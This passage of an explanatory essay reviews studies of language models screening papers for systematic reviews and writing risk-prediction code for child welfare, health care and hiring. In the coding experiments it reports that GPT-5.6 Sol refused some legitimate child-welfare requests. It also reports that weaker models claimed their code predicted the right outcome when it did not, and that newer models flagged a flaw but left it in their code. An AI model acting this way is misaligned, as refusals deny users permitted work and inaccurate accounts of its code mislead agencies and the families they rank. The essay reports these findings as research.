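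Part of the effect may come from the prompt template. Its instruction was to include any paper that "satisfies the criterion," which is confusing when the criterion is a rule for exclusion. Matching the template to each wording might have produced a smaller spread.

### Scores or a strict rule

Behrouzian and colleagues then let GPT-5.1 answer YES, UNCLEAR or NO for each criterion. Software gave each answer 2, 1 or 0 points and added the points, so a paper could score from 0 to 8. The researchers chose the minimum acceptable score, aiming to keep at least 90% of the relevant papers. They report that this method greatly reduced the differences in recall between wordings and let them trade recall against precision by changing that minimum.

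Suppose an abstract describes a randomized trial on gum disease but omits the participants' age and the length of follow-up. It scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, so it passes if the cutoff is 6 or lower. A strict yes-or-no screen may reject it at the age step.

Adding up the scores can also hide a failure on a criterion that should rule a paper out. A randomized trial of a heart drug in adults with six months of follow-up scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 as well, so no cutoff can separate the two papers. Behrouzian and colleagues describe a score of 4 as the point at which no criterion has clearly failed, but two YES answers and two NO answers also add up to 4. A team could avoid this problem by dropping any paper with a NO for the disease, whatever its total.

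The test of the cutoff was also easier than it appears. The researchers chose the cutoff on one set of abstracts and checked it on others, but all the sets contained the same 50 relevant studies and differed only in their irrelevant papers. The check therefore can't show whether the cutoff would keep 90% of the relevant studies in another review.

Asking about criteria separately had the opposite effect in a test from October 2026. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, ran eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,726 papers from 24 reviews. About 360 of the papers were relevant. With the first prompt, a model judged each criterion and also gave an overall verdict. With the second, it judged only the criteria, and software derived the verdict from a rule such as:

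> (IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)

IC stands for inclusion criterion and EC for exclusion criterion. With the strict rule, average recall fell from 0.41 to 0.38, and the models missed about ten more relevant papers on average (95% interval 4 to 16). The effect ranged from four fewer misses for Kimi K2.6 to 19 more for GPT-5.5. Precision also fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.62, so the models still passed on roughly the same number of irrelevant papers for reviewers to read.

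A long list of criteria makes such a rule risky. The 24 reviews had about eight criteria each. If a model judges each of eight criteria correctly for 95% of relevant papers, and its errors are independent, it keeps only 66% of the relevant papers.

The dental and software-engineering results are compatible because the harm comes from the rule that combines the answers. In both studies, recall suffered when one unfavourable answer could eliminate a paper. Under the dental scoring system, an UNCLEAR cost a paper only one point out of eight. The first software-engineering prompt also allowed some flexibility, because the model could give a favourable overall verdict despite a doubtful criterion. (In their summary of earlier research, Huotala and colleagues describe the dental finding the wrong way round, as if immediate exclusion had worked better than allowing an unsure answer.)

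Neither study fully isolates the effect of the combining rule. Huotala and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for applying the criteria and changed the reply format. Behrouzian and colleagues introduced the UNCLEAR answer and the scoring at the same time, so either could account for the improvement. The software-engineering models reported a probability for each criterion, and Huotala and colleagues plan to look for thresholds on such probabilities that give higher recall.

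They also rewrote the criteria for seven reviews on which the models had done badly. They split compound rules, turned negative rules into positive ones and deleted rules that can't be checked from an abstract, such as those about publication year. On average, the number of missed papers fell from 95 to 89 out of 107. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most, from 95 to 74. The direction agrees with the dental result, but they tested all the changes together, so the contribution of positive wording is unknown.

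With the first prompt, the eight recent models missed more of the relevant papers than the seven older models did, 59% on average compared with 49%. At the extremes, GPT-4o missed 128 relevant papers and passed on about 220 irrelevant ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed 221 and passed on about 45. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy of all 15 models, but GPT-4o's errors do less harm if missing a relevant paper is more than about twice as bad as reading an irrelevant one. Six of the eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might change their results.

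A team can also use software that lets people set the threshold. Huotala and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Trad and colleagues tested Rayyan, a commercial screening tool, at several thresholds and found that it excluded between 50.7% and 72.1% of the papers. ASReview, another tool, learns from the reviewers' decisions and puts the most promising records first, so the reviewers set the threshold by deciding where to stop reading. A cutoff may stop working if the prompt changes, though. Dennstädt and colleagues, whom Huotala and colleagues also cite, found that changing a rating scale from 1–5 to 1–10 significantly affected screening performance.

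### Keeping the unclear papers

Throughout their experiment, Figalová and colleagues used a rule to keep papers when in doubt. Their review covered how people interpret each other's gaze, and relevance to that subject is often hard to judge from an abstract. Both the human screeners and the models had to mark a record "Unclear" if the title and abstract didn't contain enough information, and every unclear record counted as kept.

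The study compared a single reviewer, a team of four trained assistants and several model runs on the same 1,131 records. Full-text reading later confirmed that 316 of these were eligible. Some runs gave the model about 100 records per conversation, and others gave it all 1,131 at once.

| Screener | Records kept | Eligible studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Team of assistants | 45.0% | 82.3% |
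| GPT-5.4, about 100 at a time | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 100 at a time | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, about 100 at a time | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 did about as well as the people when it received the records in smaller files, missing 55 eligible studies. It missed 105 when it received all the records at once. In a second run with the smaller files, it missed 54, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

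Even in the better arrangement, GPT-5.4 missed 55 papers despite the rule about unclear papers. The rule can prevent a miss only when the model labels a paper "Unclear", and the model had rejected these 55. Every run used the rule, so the number of misses it prevented is unknown. The researchers published the original labels, so anyone could count the "Unclear" papers as rejected and see how far recall falls.

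That calculation would measure the value of keeping unclear papers, but not the effect of telling a model to keep them. To measure that effect, researchers need to run the same records with and without the sentence "If you are unsure, keep the paper." In a third version, they could tell the model only that people will read every kept paper in full, and in a fourth, they could include an irrelevant sentence of similar length. They should also run each version several times.

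Repeating runs matters because the two GPT-5.4 runs with smaller files disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, although their totals were almost identical. Of the 316 eligible studies, 14 passed screening only in the first run and 15 only in the second. A difference of a few studies between two prompts could therefore be noise, and which studies reach the review depends partly on chance.

A team can reduce this problem by keeping every record that either run keeps. This raised the number of eligible studies found from 261 to 276 and added 55 records to read, fewer than four for each extra study. Combining the two human screens, one by the single reviewer and one by the assistants, found 310 studies. The two model runs had 40 missed studies in common, while the two human screens had only six.

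However, the result for the human pair is too favourable. The researchers read a paper in full only if at least one of four screens, two by humans and two by models, had kept it. A study that both human screens missed was therefore counted only if at least one model had kept it.

### Errors in the answer key

The same limit affects all the recall figures from the gaze review. Nobody read the 209 records rejected by all four screens: the single reviewer, the assistants, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 with about 100 records at a time. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of these records, and the researchers rechecked their titles and abstracts and concluded that two should have gone to full-text reading. Some eligible studies may therefore be missing from the count of 316. The four screens would have missed all of these studies, so their true recall would be lower than the table suggests. The other runs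 may have kept some of them, so their true recall could be higher or lower. The single reviewer also made all the final decisions about eligibility, so if that person misunderstood the criteria, the single reviewer would look better and the models would look worse.

In the software-engineering data, some labels may be based on more than the title and abstract. Two of the 24 reviews contain no rejected papers, and in one of them the models kept only 26% of the papers on average. In another review, 86% of the papers had the label "included," but the models missed 85% of those. Huotala and colleagues accept that some labels are probably wrong or based on other information. They doubt that this explains most of the errors, because in a separate study a review's original authors screened new papers and still found many mistakes by the models.

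Adam and colleagues apparently compared the models' decisions with each review's final list of studies. By that standard, a paper that the model kept but the reviewers rejected after reading it in full counts as a false positive, even if keeping it was the right decision at the screening stage.

Mistakes by human screeners also bias these tests against lenient prompts. In the 2020 trial, single screeners missed 13% of the relevant abstracts, while pairs missed 2.5%. If a model keeps a relevant study that the original reviewers overlooked, the test counts this correct decision as an error. A model instructed to keep doubtful papers should keep more of these overlooked studies, and each one would lower its measured precision.

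## Experiments in which the model chooses what to predict

The records used to make an answer key can also measure the wrong thing. This matters most when an organisation asks a language model to write a screening program, because the model may choose which outcome the program predicts and which records to train it on. People tend to accept such choices. Zhang and Coston cite a 2026 Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their model had been randomly told to favour.

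### Spending in place of need

Health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because places are limited, the risk score should identify the patients who would benefit most. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such score. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

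The score mentioned earlier predicted spending instead of need. Unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the score understated how ill Black patients were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) found that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### When past help makes a case look safe

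A program that predicts a sensible outcome can also go wrong if earlier decisions changed that outcome. American child-welfare agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and a worker decides whether to investigate each one. Some agencies are introducing risk scores, which typically predict an event such as another call about the same child. But an investigation can bring the family help, which makes another call less likely.

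In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) explain that a program trained on all past records will underestimate the risk for families who responded well to help. The agency needs to know what would happen if it did not investigate, but its records show what happened after the decisions it actually made. Zhang and Coston call this problem *decision dependency*.

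Suppose an agency received 2,000 calls last year, half about type A families, for whom help works very well, and half about type B families, for whom it does little. The numbers are invented:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls the agency investigated | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of another call after an investigation | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of another call without one | 50% | 30% |
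| Families with another call on record | 80 + 100 = 180 | 50 + 240 = 290 |
| Recorded rate | 18% | 29% |

A program trained on all the records ranks type B as riskier, although type A is far riskier if the agency does nothing. Suppose the same mix of calls arrives next year and the agency can again investigate 1,000. If it follows this program and investigates type B, 250 type B families and 500 type A families will have another call, for a total of 750. If it investigates type A instead, 100 type A families and 300 type B families will have another call, for a total of 400. Last year, when workers chose without a program, the total was 470.

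Telling the program that misses are very costly won't help. Any threshold low enough to let type A through also lets type B through.

The simplest remedy is to train only on calls that the agency didn't investigate, which gives the correct 50% and 30%. An ordinary accuracy test would make this better program look worse, because it predicts 50% for type A families and the recorded rate is 18%. Coston and colleagues therefore propose estimating a program's accuracy as if nobody had intervened. Their method combines a model of past decisions with a model of outcomes, and it still works if only one of the two models is right.

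The remedy also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the families' risk, which the data can't confirm. Suppose workers skipped 200 type A calls because the caller sounded reassuring, and only 20% of those families had another call. Nobody recorded the caller's tone, so the program would give every type A family a risk of 20% and again rank them below type B. If the agency had investigated every type A call, the program would have no type A records to train on.

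### One program, seven prompts

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models notice this problem when they write the screening program themselves. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task, an explanation of each column in the data and ten example rows, and asked for Python code. The child-welfare program predicted another call about a child. A health-care program predicted a patient's costs, to help choose who should get extra care, and an employment program predicted jobseekers' earnings, to help choose who should get job training. In each case, the program should have predicted what the outcome would be if the person did not get the help.

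The seven prompts differed in how much guidance they added. Each model answered each prompt 30 times per dataset. Six models ran in August 2026, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, ran in September.

Code counted as correct if it trained only on people who hadn't received the help, gave those people suitable weights, or trained on everyone and then set "received help" to no when making predictions. This table gives the percentage of correct programs:

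| Added to the prompt | Child welfare, older / newer models | Employment, older / newer | Health care, older / newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 23 | 20 / 78 | 0 / 2 |
| How the predictions will be used and how the help may change outcomes | 51 / 100 | 51 / 99 | 57 / 99 |
| The same, with the target stated briefly | 56 / 99 | 79 / 100 | 67 / 99 |
| The same, with the target defined in full | 68 / 100 | 78 / 100 | 72 / 99 |
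| The target in mathematical notation, with the assumption it needs | 93 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| An instruction to train only on people who didn't get the help, with the reason | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| The notation, assumption and training instruction together | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

For the newer models, a plain description of the intended use worked almost as well as full instructions, but that description included more than the use. The child-welfare version also said that an investigation might protect the child, that the model could use the agency's past decisions for training, and that the finished program must not ask for the decision because workers would make it afterwards. An agency that writes only "we will use this to decide which calls to investigate" gives the model much less help, and the experiment didn't test that sentence alone.

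The 51% for the older models in child welfare is an average of very different results. When given the description of the intended use, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct code in a combined 89 of 90 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in two of 30, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano never did. These weaker models needed to be given the method because they could not work it out from the description.

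Model strength doesn't explain all the differences between models, though. With no hint, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct child-welfare code 24 times out of 30, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also wrote only three correct employment programs, while each of the other four newer models wrote at least 26.

The employment results are probably too favourable. Those data are famous in research on the effects of job training, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from that literature. The health-care failures may matter less than one would think from the 2% figure. Only about 0.9% of the patients in those data had received the extra care, so including them would probably change most predictions very little. In the child-welfare data, by contrast, the agency had investigated about half of the calls. The researchers never ran the code, so the size of the errors is unknown.

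Describing the intended use also made one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to refuse the task. It sometimes declined to write a program that ranked individual children, citing concerns about the families. Across two versions of the child-welfare data, it declined 21 of the 60 requests with no hint and 2 of the 180 that described how workers would use the predictions. The table leaves out these refusals.

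### Acknowledging the problem without fixing it

In many of their failures, the newer models noticed the problem but didn't fix it. With no hint, 57% of their child-welfare answers explained that past investigations had affected the records and then left the problem in the code. The figure was 40% in health care and 14% in employment. GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare answers and fixed it in none.

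One explanation is that the models followed the prompt literally. It contained a request for "a predictive model for re_referred", the column that recorded another call, before it mentioned future screening decisions. A model could reasonably predict that column and add a warning. Of the 86 child-welfare answers that acknowledged the problem without fixing it, 63 included a clear statement that the program didn't predict what would happen without an investigation. In health care, only 25 of 60 did. With or without that statement, a reader who runs the code without reading the text gets the wrong ranking.

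Once the prompt described the intended use, this mismatch fell below 1% in all three settings for the newer models. These models could evidently fix the problem, but did so reliably only when the prompt made clear that it mattered.

In the older models, the same descriptions also led to more misleading claims, mostly that the code predicted the right outcome when it didn't. These claims appeared in 3.8% of answers with no hint and 8.1% with the three prompts that described the intended use. One answer described its program as ranking cases by the risk "if a case were not screened in", although the program was trained on both investigated and uninvestigated cases. A weaker model can repeat the wording of a better prompt without changing its method, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

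Asking the models about their own code helps a little in identifying wrong programs. The researchers asked the older models how confident they were that their child-welfare programs avoided the distortion, and allowed "N/A" for code that wasn't written to do so. When asked for a percentage, the models chose N/A for 306 of 410 wrong programs and 104 of 830 correct ones. But in 331 of 1,260 cases, a model chose N/A when asked for a percentage and gave a confidence level when asked to pick a category.

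Zhang and Coston recommend checking the code itself to see which column it predicts, which records it trains on and how it produces a prediction. The person checking also has to judge whether the method's assumption is plausible. When the prompt told models to train only on people who hadn't received the help, just 2.4% of the older models' correct answers and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption. An agency could get the code it asked for without learning that unrecorded facts, such as a caller's tone, might make the method fail.

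Claude Opus 4.8 graded all the answers, including its own. Its grades for the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 checks on newer models. Its grades for the explanations matched somewhat less often, so the percentages for acknowledgement are less certain.

### What to write down and what to leave out

Zhang and Coston's best prompts worked because they supplied one decisive fact or instruction. Employers and hospitals could include many more facts and instructions. Yang and colleagues found that models meet many requirements even when the prompt omits them, but that omitting a requirement lowered accuracy on it by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

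Such guesses can disappear when the supplier changes the model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Accuracy also varied more with the rest of the prompt for unstated requirements than for stated ones.

Putting every requirement in the prompt can also make a model less likely to meet each one. Models met 98.7% of requirements that stood alone in a prompt, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% on average when there were 19. The drop was much larger for some requirements, such as "use analogies and examples", where GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 81.3 points.

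An average of 85% may be too low, because an answer usually has to meet every requirement. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, most newer than GPT-4o, with up to 12 rules at a time and found that failures on different rules were nearly independent. If this also held for GPT-4o, an 85% average on 19 requirements would mean that at most about 5% of its answers met all of them.

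In Vasileva's own tests, models given eight rules followed about 41% of the individual rules, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. The chance of following every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Planning the answer first didn't help. Letting a model correct itself or taking the best of five attempts allowed only one or two more rules.

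These rules were deliberately awkward, such as requiring an essay to avoid a certain letter or have an exact number of paragraphs. A sentence like "recruiters will read every file you pass" doesn't restrict the wording of the answer, so a prompt with eight such facts may cause much less trouble. However, the general decline is well established, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes it as a finding that several studies have replicated.

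How well a model follows instructions depends on where they apply as well as how many there are. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents with up to 80 requirements, each attached to one section. GPT-5.5 met 96% of them by a weighted score. When there were far fewer requirements but each applied to the whole document, GPT-5.5 scored only 71% and no model scored above 85%.

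Adding requirements to other sections hardly affected how strong models handled a given section. GPT-5.5 lost about 1.5% with each step up in the number of requirements elsewhere, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. For a long hiring policy, this suggests putting the rule about degrees beside the education criterion and the rule about career breaks beside work history, instead of listing both at the top. Nobody has tested that on résumés. Also, another model graded many of the requirements in this experiment, and its grades agreed only moderately with people's.

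A true and relevant detail can also cause a model to make mistakes. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 solved a programming problem only after the researchers made the description less precise. In nine of them, a stated limit, such as the size of the input, had led the model towards a faulty shortcut. The cases were selected because the less precise description worked, so they don't show that vaguer prompts are better on average.

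Yang and colleagues got better results by choosing which requirements to include. Models met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being told to. A search procedure that dropped unhelpful requirements raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. An employer can probably leave out "be clear and professional", but not the number of interview places or the fact that nobody rereads rejected files.

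Finding the missing facts is harder than pruning the redundant ones. Running a prompt several times and checking whether the answers disagree may not reveal that something is missing. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this method on short programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. All ten attempts gave equivalent programs in 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test. The models had settled on one reading, so their answers gave no sign that another was possible. None of Astra's 30 child-welfare programs predicted the right outcome, so an agency that compared them in the same way might have found them consistent and been wrongly reassured.

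Having the model ask questions first works better. According to *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), the losses from incomplete prompts can hardly be reduced without information from the user. When models asked for missing information, using guidelines on what a good prompt should contain, the share of programming tasks with incomplete prompts that they solved at the first attempt rose by 33 percentage points. An employer could ask a screening model what it needs to know about the vacancy before giving it any résumés.

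### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A better prompt can direct a model to the right outcome only if the data contain that outcome. In the child-welfare experiment, the records included families whom the agency hadn't investigated, so one sentence in the prompt was enough to direct the model to the right outcome.

The health-care programs had a second fault that no prompt in the study addressed. Even with full guidance and correct code, they predicted what a patient would *cost* without extra care, which is still a poor stand-in for need, as Zhang and Coston acknowledge. If a hospital's records also contain direct signs of illness, such as badly controlled blood pressure, a user can prompt the model to predict those instead. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that such a switch can improve both accuracy and fairness. If the records contain only bills, writing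 "predict medical need, not spending" changes only what the prediction is called.

Child welfare has the same gap. Agencies want to prevent harm, but they record whether somebody calls again. A child whose harm goes unreported counts as a success in the data, and a program trained on those data will learn to treat similar children as safe.

A program can predict spending or repeat calls extremely well and still have a large proxy gap. The code reviewers had a different problem, which was that their risk estimates were too weak for any stated cost to fix. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict or something else. The test compares how well the same scores predict different outcomes, so it also requires measurements of those outcomes.

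Employers face a version of this problem when they ask a model to learn from old hiring files. Records of who got an interview show whom past recruiters liked. Performance ratings are closer to what the employer wants to predict, but they exist only for people the firm hired, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. An employer could collect some of the missing evidence by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants its screener rejects.
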